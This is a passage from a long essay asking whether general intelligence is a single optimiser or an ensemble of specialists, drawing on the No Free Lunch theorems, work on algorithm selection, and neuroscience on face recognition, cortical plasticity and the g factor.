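In Wolpert's theorem, a learner is any rule that takes in data and produces guesses, regardless of how it works inside. DragonGod's ensemble is also a learner, because it takes examples from a domain, picks one or more specialists and uses them on new problems. If all problems are equally likely, the ensemble does no better than random guessing.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes the same point about cross-validation, a common way to choose between learners. A researcher trains each candidate on part of the data, tests it on the rest and keeps the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all problems, the two procedures do equally well on unseen examples. The theorems therefore apply to a method for selecting specialists as much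 as to any single learner, and any assumption that justifies the selection method might also justify the single learner.

The usual reply to the theorems is that real problems are not all equally likely. Wolpert accepts this but says it isn't enough. A search method's overall performance is the sum, over all problems, of each problem's probability times the method's success on it. The method therefore has to suit the probabilities, and we can't tell which method does just from knowing that they are unequal. If we average over all possible sets of probabilities, every method performs equally well again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average repeats the original assumption one level up by giving every set of probabilities equal weight, which they think Wolpert has yet to justify.

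Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls weighting all problems equally absurd for the real world. It presents Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs, as evidence that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, even if nobody specifies what that structure is. Wolpert answers that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems are likely. He is right, but the assumption is very broad, and a single learner can make it. Wolpert shows only that some assumption is necessary, so the single-optimiser hypothesis can still hold if one assumption fits most of the real world.

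Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe many standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses that the user considers suitable for the problem. Theorists can then show that an algorithm makes good use of whatever model it receives. On this account, one algorithm can serve every domain, but each domain may need its own model, which someone or something has to supply. Veness and colleagues supplied it by hand when they decided what their Pacman agent would perceive.

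### A very exploitable world can still need many specialists

DragonGod does not claim that the theorems forbid general intelligence, but expects it to look like a single optimiser in a very exploitable world and like an ensemble in a less exploitable one. We can take "exploitability", DragonGod's term, to mean how far the best possible method beats random search. Worlds range from those with no structure to exploit to those where a formula gives every answer.

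This can't hold in a world with no structure, where an ensemble does as badly as any other learner. Specialists need structure they can exploit in their own domains.

The reader who distinguished the three kinds of agent challenged the claim with two imaginary families of landscapes, in which height stands for score. Every landscape in the first family has a broad, rounded hill covered in heavy noise that changes from problem to problem. The noise makes this family hard to exploit, but the best approach is still to use one simple model of the hill. Each landscape in the second family is a nearly flat plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes. This family is very exploitable, but a solver has to locate the spikes and deal with each one separately.

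If the plain has a million points and 100 spikes that move to random places in every problem, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives an average of (1,000,000 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 9,900 tries, to find the first spike. No method can beat that average. The counterexample therefore works only if the spikes stay where they are, because a solver that has learned their positions can then find one on its first try.

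A list of a hundred positions is hardly an ensemble, since one lookup rule can read the whole list. But if each spike stands for a domain with its own best method, such as chess openings or the layout of a particular city, a solver might need a hundred methods, even though each is extremely effective. Exploitability measures how much structure there is, but whether a solver needs one optimiser or many depends on how much of that structure the domains share.

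DragonGod replied that this was the part of the post they were least confident about, and declined to discuss it. In the post, DragonGod also infers from the human brain's specialised circuits that the world is not exploitable enough to escape the theorems. The spikes undermine this inference too, because evolution could have produced many specialised circuits even in a very exploitable world. The reader guessed that simple principles underlie the world but historical accidents have made them appear differently in different places. The best response might then be a general way of learning specialised optimisers.

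### How much structure do real problems share?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share a great deal, and that neural networks suit them because both favour simplicity. They start with their own version of the theorem. If a classifier predicts labels well, one can use it to compress them, because likely labels need only short codes. Random labels can't be compressed, so no classifier much shorter than the data can predict them well. For n random yes-or-no labels and a classifier p, the average penalty per label is, apart from some small terms, at least

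1 − K(p)/n bits

where K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier. The penalty is the logarithmic one from the discussion of Solomonoff's predictor, so guessing fifty-fifty costs exactly one bit. With a million random labels, a 10,000-bit classifier can bring that down to about 0.99 bits at best.

Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on real tables and image collections, then used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the tables, the compressed labels and the description of the network together took up much less space than the original labels. The labels in these datasets are therefore not random, so the theorems' assumption that all possible labelings have equal weight is wrong for them.

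A second experiment tested whether a network built for one domain could learn in others. Convolutional networks, a standard design for computer vision, detect small patterns that can appear anywhere in an image. Goldblum and colleagues turned rows of tables into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. The tables covered subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and the order of their columns had no meaning. The networks still did well on new rows. A formula based only on training error and the compressed size of the trained network accounted for most of their accuracy.

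This is good evidence that the bias of a vision network is less narrow than its design suggests, but it doesn't show that the network is as good as a method designed for tables. Each table also had its own trained network, so the learning procedure carried over from one table to the next, but knowledge of airlines, for example, did not.

Untrained language models have a bias towards simplicity too. The team generated sequences of ten binary digits from copies of GPT-2 whose parameters were still random. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so a row of ten zeros has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Sequences with shorter blocks were exponentially more likely, and training on text made the preference stronger. In another test, GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer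 formulas. For example, the short formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The GPT-2 result shows mainly that untrained networks tend to repeat themselves. Repetition is a very general kind of structure, but the structure of chess is far more complex.

### The cost of choosing

If one learner doesn't suit every problem, a program could try many and keep the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate how much this costs in data. With N learners and n validation examples, which the learners haven't trained on, the following holds for all the learners at once with probability 1 − δ:

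true error ≤ validation error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

They imagine choosing among 100 million learners with 20,000 validation examples, and report that the gap will be less than 3.4 percentage points with a probability above 99%, but the formula gives 2.4 points. It gives 1.1 points for a single learner, so choosing among 100 million adds only 1.3 points. The increase is small because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of learners.

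This result is compatible with Wolpert's claim about anti-cross-validation. If the labels were random, all 100 million learners would have validation errors near 50%, and the selected learner's true error would also be about 50%. The formula guarantees that validation errors are close to true errors, but not that any learner has a low error.

In DragonGod's glue, a selector can consider an enormous catalogue of specialists without overfitting if it has thousands of examples. DragonGod doesn't specify how many examples the selector gets. With only 20 examples and 100 million candidates, the formula allows a gap of 76 points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. A selector with so few examples must start with strong assumptions about which specialists are likely to be right. Running 100 million learners would also take a huge amount of computation. Goldblum and colleagues call the procedure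 impractical, but use it to show that data isn't the obstacle.

They also combined two vision networks into what they call a single learner. GoogLeNet, the smaller one, does better on small datasets, and ViT-B/16 does better on large ones. The combination takes a weighted average of their outputs, with a penalty that keeps it from relying on the larger network unless the data justify it. It worked well on both small and large datasets. One could just as well call this an ensemble of two, but both networks recognise images, so it isn't composite in the sense that matters here.

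### One set of settings, or a team of solvers

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It learns a model of its environment and trains on futures the model predicts. The tasks included Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft, where it learned to collect diamonds without examples of human play. This was a large advance on MC-AIXI-CTW, whose builders chose new settings for each problem. But DreamerV3 trained a new network for each task, so its success supports the idea of a single general learning rule rather than a single trained network that can do every task.

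SATzilla takes the opposite approach to problems such as 3-SAT. It measures features of each problem, such as the number of conditions per variable, predicts how long each solver in its collection would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. It won several medals at a 2007 international competition for such solvers. Successors such as AutoFolio also automate the design of the method that selects the solver.

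Such a team has an advantage because its members differ. Suppose solver A takes one second on half of the problems and 1,000 seconds on the rest, and solver B does the reverse. Either alone averages about 500 seconds, while a selector that picks the faster solver 90% of the time averages about 101. Alternating between the two solvers takes only two seconds and needs no selector. But alternation gets slower with each added solver, and Levin's universal search, which includes every program, is the extreme case. Selection becomes worthwhile when there are many candidates and the examples contain good clues about which will work.

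SATzilla is close to a working version of DragonGod's selection function, but all its solvers work on one type of problem, and a single procedure chooses among them. DreamerV3 and SATzilla could each succeed under either hypothesis. Their results supplement the theorems with evidence about which kinds of structure certain real problems share.

### What the critics of general intelligence can claim

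In 2017, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, cited the theorems in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that if no method beats chance across all possible problems, intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds and has regularities that a mind can exploit. DragonGod considers this an elegant answer.

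Chollet justifiably concluded that every problem-solver depends on assumptions about its problems. But the theorems don't limit how broad those assumptions can be, and one as broad as "problems in a world with stable physical laws" might be specific enough. Yudkowsky also justifiably rejected equal weights. But a regular world may have many unrelated regularities, as the hundred spikes illustrate. His reply therefore removes an objection to general intelligence without showing that general intelligence is one optimiser.

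The argument resumed in December 2025, when LeCun clashed with Hassabis and Musk. Goldfeder and colleagues, in a paper LeCun co-wrote, answer Hassabis and Musk partly with a counting argument. They are certainly right that people can represent only a minute fraction of all possible functions. There are 2^64 black-and-white pictures of 64 pixels, and so 2^(2^64) ways to sort them into two groups. A memory of a quadrillion bits can represent at most 2^(10^15) of these, a negligible fraction. But any physical system, including a team of specialists, faces the same limit, and almost all of those sortings are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn.

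The no free lunch theorems concern guesses about cases the learner hasn't seen. They don't contradict Hassabis's claim about what a brain could learn given enough time, memory and data, because enough data can cover every case. They also don't refute Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss as infeasible. That definition gives more weight to simple environments, so it uses a different average from the theorems. Cryptography gives a better reason to doubt that any efficient agent could do well in all computable environments.

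Under the heading "Why Specialization Wins", the paper draws a stronger conclusion from the theorems. It argues that better performance requires assumptions about the problem, so a system that concentrates on one task will usually beat one that divides its resources. For example, it says an AI for folding proteins shouldn't also fold laundry, and it cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a success of specialisation. The theorems support the need for assumptions but not the claim about resources, because they ignore computing time and set no limit on memory.

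That claim needs its own support, and whether it holds depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose ten tasks each need 100 hours of training. If they have nothing in common, one system needs 1,000 hours to learn them all, the same as ten specialists. If 80 of each task's 100 hours go to learning things that all ten tasks require, one system can learn those things once and needs only 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 hours. If it still trained for 1,000 hours, it could use the other 720 to get better at every task. But learning one task can also interfere with another, which Goldfeder and colleagues give as a reason to expect specialists to win. Only evidence on transfer can show whether the gain from shared learning is larger than the loss from interference.

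Their one exception is that a system that does both jobs might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different inputs to different parts of a network. This makes their prediction hard to test from outside, because they could credit any success by a general system to specialists within it. They also say that the brain is "a system of systems", and infer that no single system will be able to adapt as people do. Whether that follows depends on how the brain's systems become specialised, which we can't learn from a theorem about averages over all possible problems.

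## Is the human brain one learning system or a set of specialised circuits?

The adult human brain has regions that specialise in faces, speech and movement, and DragonGod's case for the ensemble hypothesis rests mostly on them. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* says that people inherit some narrow optimisers, such as the circuits for recognising faces and understanding speech, and develop others through practice, as pianists and chess players do. If people inherit most of their narrow optimisers, evolution assembled the ensemble, but if they develop most of them, a single procedure in the brain could still be building them.

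### Losing faces and keeping flowers

Face recognition is DragonGod's main example. In *The fusiform face area* (1997), Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun scanned 15 people with fMRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity. In 12 of them, an area on the underside of the brain was significantly more active when they looked at faces than at common objects. In further tests on groups of five, this area responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands.

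Electrical stimulation can show whether the brain needs an area for a task, which a scan can't. In *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, Allison, Ginter and colleagues studied 24 patients with electrodes on the surface of their visual cortex. Small regions produced a distinctive signal for faces but not for cars or butterflies. Passing a current through these regions often left the patients temporarily unable to name familiar faces.

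DragonGod relies most on prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise faces. *Are faces special?* (Riddoch, Johnston and colleagues, 2008) describes F.B., a store detective who suffered damage to the right side of her brain at 30. She couldn't name any of 30 famous people from photographs, although her husband confirmed she had known them all. Yet she named 75 of 76 drawings of objects, and she named 90% of a set of flowers, compared with 72% for people of her age. She could also judge a stranger's age about as well as anyone, and she correctly identified the sex of 94 of 96 faces with the hair removed. But when two photographs showed the same person from different angles, she recognised the match only once in 48 trials.

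After a road accident in 1988, a man known as CK lost the ability to recognise objects but could still recognise faces. His case counts against the possibility that F.B.'s symptoms came from slight damage to a general system, with faces affected because they are harder to tell apart than flowers. If that were so, nobody should have trouble with objects but not faces. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997), in *What is special about face recognition?*, report that CK could no longer recognise the aircraft he had once known well, and that he once left a cup of coffee untouched because he couldn't tell it from the other containers on the desk. On one set of photographs, he recognised 66 famous people, while 12 people of similar age and education averaged 54. On another set he scored 53, and they again averaged 54.

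CK did much worse than other people when faces were upside down or when their top and bottom halves didn't line up. Moscovitch and colleagues conclude that people normally use two systems for faces, one that responds to the arrangement of an upright face and one that processes both faces and objects part by part. CK's part-by-part system was damaged. His case and F.B.'s together are good evidence that the adult brain recognises faces and objects with partly separate systems.

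It is less certain that this machinery is only for faces. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues found that the face area also became more active when people looked at things they were expert in, such as cars, birds or invented objects called greebles. According to *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, some of the evidence in this dispute has not held up well, but high-resolution scans suggest the area contains several centres that respond to different kinds of things.

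DragonGod also says that people with prosopagnosia, whether acquired or present from birth, can generally still tell objects apart. This is doubtful for people who have had it from birth. *Congenital prosopagnosia without object agnosia?* (Geskin and Behrmann, 2017) reviewed 40 years of such cases. Of the 238 people who had been adequately tested, 191 (80%) also had trouble with objects. Researchers still disagree about the rest. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* argues that several of the clearest cases recognised objects accurately but unusually slowly. But *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition* (Gerlach and Starrfelt, 2024) tested 21 new people and found that they performed normally with objects, contrary to the pair's earlier study of ten.

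### Specialists that experience makes

DragonGod was particularly struck by perceptual narrowing, in which infants get worse at telling some faces apart as they grow. Pascalis, de Haan and Nelson (2002), in *Is face processing species-specific during the first year of life?*, showed six-month-olds, nine-month-olds and adults a face, then the same face next to a new one. Looking longer at the new face indicates that the person can tell the two apart. Six-month-olds did this for human and monkey faces, while nine-month-olds and adults did it only for human faces. A similar change happens with race. *Perceptual Narrowing in Speech and Face Recognition* reports that white infants could distinguish faces within four ethnic groups at three months, within two at six months, and only within their own at nine months.

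DragonGod argues that a fully general algorithm for perceiving faces would not narrow like this, but a general learner with limited capacity might well do so. If it sees many human faces and no monkey faces, it benefits from sharpening the distinctions it uses and gains nothing by keeping the others. Speech perception narrows at nearly the same ages. *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing* describes a classic experiment in which English infants of six to eight months distinguished two Hindi consonants as well as Hindi-speaking adults did, but infants of ten to twelve months could not.

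The loss also depends on experience and isn't always permanent. In *Perceptual Training Prevents the Emergence of the Other Race Effect during Infancy*, white infants whose parents showed them picture books of Chinese faces between six and nine months could still tell such faces apart at nine months. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* found that two weeks of exposure restored 12-month-olds' ability to distinguish monkeys by their voices. Simpson (2011) found that infants of four to six months could tell sheep apart by their faces, infants of nine to eleven months showed no sign of this ability, and adults had it. Narrowing therefore gives DragonGod evidence that perception becomes specialised, but little evidence that the specialisation is innate.

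A more direct test is to raise an animal without the experience. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024) describes macaques that Arcaro, Livingstone and their colleagues raised for a year without letting them see a face. The carers wore masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys. Scans then showed no face regions, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in the usual places. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of normally raised monkeys.

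Practice can also create regions specialised for things the brain can't have evolved to recognise. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed regions for those symbols, and children who had played a lot of Pokémon developed regions for its characters. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet people who can read have a region for text that illiterate people lack.

These regions form in much the same place in each member of a species, which suggests that the brain does inherit something. Arcaro and Livingstone think it inherits maps in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. The monkey's visual cortex already contains these maps at birth. The parts that handle the centre of the view respond most strongly to small, curved shapes, while those that handle the edges respond most strongly to long, straight ones. Monkeys and people look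 directly at faces, which are full of curves, so a face region develops in the central part of the map, which was already best suited to faces.

They may inherit an interest in faces as well. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that still preferred to look at faces after several months without seeing any. This fits poorly with the masked-carer experiment, in which the monkeys preferred to look at hands, although that experiment lasted longer. An innate attraction to anything resembling a face wouldn't need a complex mechanism. It could simply direct the infant's gaze, which would give a general learner thousands of examples.

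### Cortex that changes jobs

If experience builds the brain's specialised circuits, different experience should be able to build different circuits from the same tissue. DragonGod acknowledges some evidence for this. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to sounds and to the touch of Braille letters. It also seems to help them read Braille. In 2000, Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from early life, who had read Braille fluently until a stroke damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain. Afterwards she could feel the dots but couldn't read them.

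The blind brain's organisation doesn't come entirely from experience, however. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, blind people learned to interpret simple drawings of faces that a device had turned into sound. The sounds activated the left face area, which had never received an image of a face. Some researchers conclude that evolution reserved the area for faces, whichever sense supplies them. Arcaro and Livingstone reply that the brain's maps for vision, touch and hearing line up with each other, so information about the same kind of thing tends to arrive in the same place. Both explanations require some inherited structure.

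DragonGod also mentions experiments in infant monkeys, in which a region became visual cortex because the researchers had connected the eyes to it. In the best-known experiments of this kind, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets. They removed the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut the sound input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. The fibres grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so signals from the eye reached the auditory cortex. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in normal visual cortex do, and they formed a map of the field of view.

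In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether such ferrets could see with their auditory cortex. They rewired one side of each ferret's brain, then trained the animal to go one way for a reward when it heard a sound and the other way when it saw a light. During training, the lights appeared only where the normal side could see them. The researchers then put a light where only the rewired side could see it, and the ferrets went the way they had learned to go for a light. Using the rewired pathway, the ferrets could also tell apart stripes of different widths, although they saw less fine detail than with a normal one.

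The auditory cortex thus took over some visual processing, which suggests that the auditory and visual cortex learn in similar ways. But the visual map in the rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal one, so the region kept some of its original character. The experiments also show only that one sensory area can substitute for another early in life. They didn't test whether auditory cortex could learn a task such as planning a delivery round.

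### A common layout

The structure of the cortex also suggests that it is one learning system. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that an area handles vision or touch because of what it connects to. Most of the cortex has six layers, with similar types of cells and similar connections between the layers. In 1980 Andrew Rockel and colleagues counted neurons in narrow strips through the full depth of the cortex, in several areas and species. Nearly every strip had about 110 neurons, but strips from the primary visual cortex of primates had about two and a half times as many.

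Later work found less uniformity. In 2008 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the number of neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortex varies about threefold between primate species. The layers also differ between areas, and the layer that receives most of the sensory input is thin or hard to find in motor cortex. A similar layout is also weak evidence for a similar procedure, since two computers with identical chips can run completely different programs. The layout is stronger evidence when combined with the rewired ferrets, in which changing the input was enough to change much of what the tissue did.

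### A network for hard tasks

The evidence so far concerns perception, which DragonGod chose partly because evolution has had longer to refine it than abstract reasoning. For reasoning, the best candidate for general machinery is the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become more active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, searched scans of 449 people for areas that were more active during a harder memory task than an easier one, during reasoning about patterns than simple matching, and during arithmetic than listening to a story. Ten areas on each side of the brain met all three conditions.

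*Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* reports scans of 60 adults who did 12 parts of an intelligence test. The overlap between the places that two tasks activated averaged 0.8 and was never below 0.7, on a scale from 0 (no places shared) to 1 (all shared). But these maps compared each task with rest, so they include anything that all the tasks required, such as looking at a screen. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used a better design, which *Structure, function and connectivity fingerprints of the frontal eye field* describes. They gave each person easy and hard versions of tasks as different as arithmetic and remembering locations. Much the same frontal and parietal regions were more active during the hard versions.

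Even this overlap need not mean that one procedure does all the tasks. A single point in a typical scan covers hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* points out that a region can look general either because each of its neurons is flexible or because it contains many small groups of neurons that each handle something different. DragonGod could accept the second kind of region as a smaller-scale ensemble.

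Studying people with brain damage is a better test of whether the network matters for reasoning. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan (who had proposed the network) and others studied 80 patients with damage to limited parts of the cortex. They tested the patients' fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve new problems without relying on knowledge. Damage inside the network predicted lower scores, while damage outside it did not.

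Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) found conflicting evidence in a larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*. They gave 227 patients and 165 healthy people a short reasoning test that involved choosing the missing piece of a pattern. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy people, especially if the damage was on the right. Whether the damage affected the multiple-demand network made no difference.

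This is weaker evidence against Duncan's theory than it seems. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had some damage to the network, which left only 23 for comparison. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured damage as the share of each lesion that fell inside the network. A lesion of 2 cubic centimetres that is entirely inside scores 100%, while a lesion of 40 cubic centimetres that is half inside scores 50%, although it destroys ten times as much of the network. The study does give good reason to think that the frontal regions matter more than the parietal ones.

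The network also isn't responsible for everything we would call general intelligence. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, note that some patients have more trouble with complex everyday tasks than their loss of fluid intelligence explains.

The network's function is still uncertain, but one proposal closely resembles DragonGod's glue. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* suggests that complex behaviour requires the brain to select and assemble the right components for each stage of a task. For example, a courier looking for a recipient in a crowded lobby would use this network to switch between finding the way and matching faces. DragonGod likewise guessed that people have some general machinery for planning and learning on top of their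 specialised circuits. A brain organised this way is an ensemble with a general coordinator. People typically seem to have both parts, since *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* reports a 14-minute scan that reliably finds the specialised regions and the general network in individual people.

### Modules for thinking

Some psychologists think specialised circuits underlie all of thought, a view called massive modularity. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife. One of their arguments is that a general learner often can't find out what works. Inbreeding harms a person's descendants, for example, but nobody could discover this by trial and error in time to benefit. On their account, evolution instead gave people an aversion to mating with those they grew up with.

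The best-known evidence for specialised circuits comes from a card puzzle. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Usually fewer than a quarter get it right. About three quarters do when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, although the logic is the same. Cosmides argued in 1989 that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. But in 1995 Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto got similar improvements with rules that had nothing to do with cheating, by making the cards that could break the rule more obviously relevant, so the puzzle doesn't establish that a cheat detector exists.

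Sperber himself defends massive modularity. He argues that modules can take other modules' outputs as inputs, so long chains of them can produce flexible thought. He also distinguishes what a module evolved to handle from what it actually handles. A module for faces may also respond to a mask or a cartoon, so evolved modules can take on new cultural uses. In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), the philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a weaker version. His modules can break down separately and work largely without access to the rest of the mind, but they needn't be innate, and people combine their outputs partly by talking to themselves. This version is easier to defend because it claims less, and a brain that learned all its modules could satisfy it.

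The philosopher Jerry Fodor made modules famous with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), but he thought they handled mainly perception and language. A perceptual module is fast partly because it uses little of what a person knows. For example, two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. Deciding what to believe is different, because anything a person knows might be relevant. A courier who finds nobody at home may draw on knowledge of school holidays, football fixtures or the weather to work out why.

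Fodor later added an objection that also applies to DragonGod's ensemble. If a cheat detector works only on social exchanges, something must first recognise which situations are social exchanges. That mechanism has to consider every kind of situation, so it is more general than the detector. Clark Barrett, an anthropologist, replied in 2005 that modules could work like enzymes in a cell, which meet every molecule but act only on those that fit them, so no dispatcher is needed. This is possible in principle, but each module's input conditions must then determine which problems it handles, and a new kind of problem may not fit any module. Someone who learns to read X-rays, for example, must somehow acquire a module that accepts them.

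In the LessWrong post *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell argues instead that the brain's specialised regions come mostly from a general learning system. Steven Byrnes develops a similar view in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), also on LessWrong. He estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, learns "from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless until it has learned something. He thinks the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, with different settings and connections in different places. The remaining few percent, mostly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contain innate circuits that control things like hunger and pain and guide the rest towards what is worth learning.

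Byrnes's account fits most of the evidence here. It explains the rewired ferrets and the Pokémon regions, and an innate circuit outside the cortex could draw a newborn's attention to faces. But it isn't quite a single-optimiser view of the brain, because Byrnes thinks that structures such as the cerebellum learn by different rules from the cortex, and the innate circuits are specialists. His account attributes most of the brain's generality to one learning algorithm, so it is a version of the idea that an agent builds its own specialists.

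### What fits in a genome

Defenders of the learning view often argue that the human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to specify, so the whole genome holds 750 megabytes. The brain has some 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Specifying which of about 86 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes 36 bits, so a full list would take 450 terabytes, or 600,000 times the size of the genome.

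The genome also has to build the rest of the body, and much of it seems to do little. Natural selection is estimated to preserve close to 10% of it, or about 75 megabytes. The senses provide much more information. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, an eye sends as many bits in ten minutes as the whole genome contains, although most of what it sends is repetitive.

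The genome can't contain a list of the brain's connections. Most of the detail must come from learning, from chance, or from short rules that generate a lot of wiring, just as a short program can print a million digits of π. Arcaro and Livingstone suggest one such rule, in which genes fix the position of the first map for each sense, and each map then produces a mirror image in the neighbouring cortex until the maps fill the space.

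The argument doesn't show that the brain has only one learning algorithm, or that experience rather than evolution produces its specialised circuits. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, though its genome is slightly smaller than ours. The human genome's 750 megabytes could hold 250 unrelated programs the size of MC-AIXI-CTW, the 3-megabyte agent that learned Pacman. The genome therefore has plenty of room for an ensemble, as long as each specialist has a compact description.

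The human genome shows that a recipe for something that can grow into a general intelligence needs at most 6 billion bits. That is far longer than AIXItl's page or so of code but far shorter than a list of the brain's synapses. This limit assumes that a living cell reads the recipe and that the child then has years of experience. A cell works very differently from an ordinary computer, so translating the recipe into computer code could make it much longer.

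### Was evolution stuck?

DragonGod counts the brain's specialised circuits as evidence for the ensemble hypothesis, but questions how strong this evidence is. Evolution can only modify what already exists, and each change has to work well enough for the animal to survive. Human ancestors may have had an ensemble long before they had much general intelligence, and there may have been no series of workable steps from that ensemble to a simpler design.

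Evolution does get stuck in this way. In giraffes, the nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up, a detour of several metres. The route was short in fishlike ancestors that had no neck, and no small change has shortened it since. DragonGod thinks a brain might have a similar history, but is sceptical that the ensemble is pure accident.

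The evidence on experience supports that scepticism to some extent. Every child who learns to read develops a new specialised circuit, so specialisation can't be only an inherited leftover that evolution failed to remove. Something about how the cortex learns produces it again in each generation.

However, that learning process is a product of evolution, and it works under constraints that other minds might not share. Long nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals, so a brain benefits from keeping neurons that work together close to each other. Some of its separate regions may exist mainly for this reason, and a learner that didn't have to keep its connections short could spread the same knowledge through the whole system.

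## Does getting better in one domain make a mind better in others?

The two hypotheses differ most on whether learning in one domain helps in others, which a map of the brain's specialised regions doesn't show. If the mind uses one procedure for every domain, anything that improves it should improve performance in all of them. With a fixed team of specialists, getting better at chess would not make someone better at recognising faces. DragonGod's ensemble falls in between, since improving its ability to make specialists would mostly speed up the learning of new domains.

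However, training may only add knowledge of one domain without improving the procedure. A lack of transfer is therefore evidence against a single optimiser only if the training would be expected to improve something general.

### Why people's test scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as French and mathematics. He proposed that all the subjects drew on one general ability, which psychologists call g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the pattern holds across many populations, and that a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests. A factor is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of that variation as possible.

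*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) argues that "intelligence" is a useful word for the same reason as "strength", because the different kinds usually go together. It gives a correlation of 0.72 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The strength of a person's two hands correlates about as closely, at 0.76. But a correlation between two abilities doesn't mean that training one will improve the other. People with strong arms usually have strong legs too, even though lifting weights with the arms does little for the legs.

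Nor does it tell us that a general ability exists. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, unrelated abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose people have 100 independent abilities that all vary equally, each test draws on a random half of them, and a score is the sum of those 50. Two tests then have about 25 abilities in common, and their correlation is:

abilities in common / abilities per test = 25 / 50 = 0.5

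With ten such tests, the leading factor accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55 percent, of the variation, which is within the usual human range. Krakauer adds that the general factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Total scores on two sets of 20 tests each, drawn up in Thomson's way, would also correlate at 0.95, because each set would cover nearly all of the 100 abilities. The high correlation is therefore not strong evidence that the general factors measure one real thing.

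Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent but help each other grow. A child who reads well picks up more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural level plus 0.3 times the level of the other:

reading = R + 0.3 × vocabulary
vocabulary = V + 0.3 × reading

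If R and V are unrelated and vary equally, the finished abilities correlate at 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55. Again there is no general ability, but here training transfers, because anything that raises R by one point raises vocabulary by about a third of a point.

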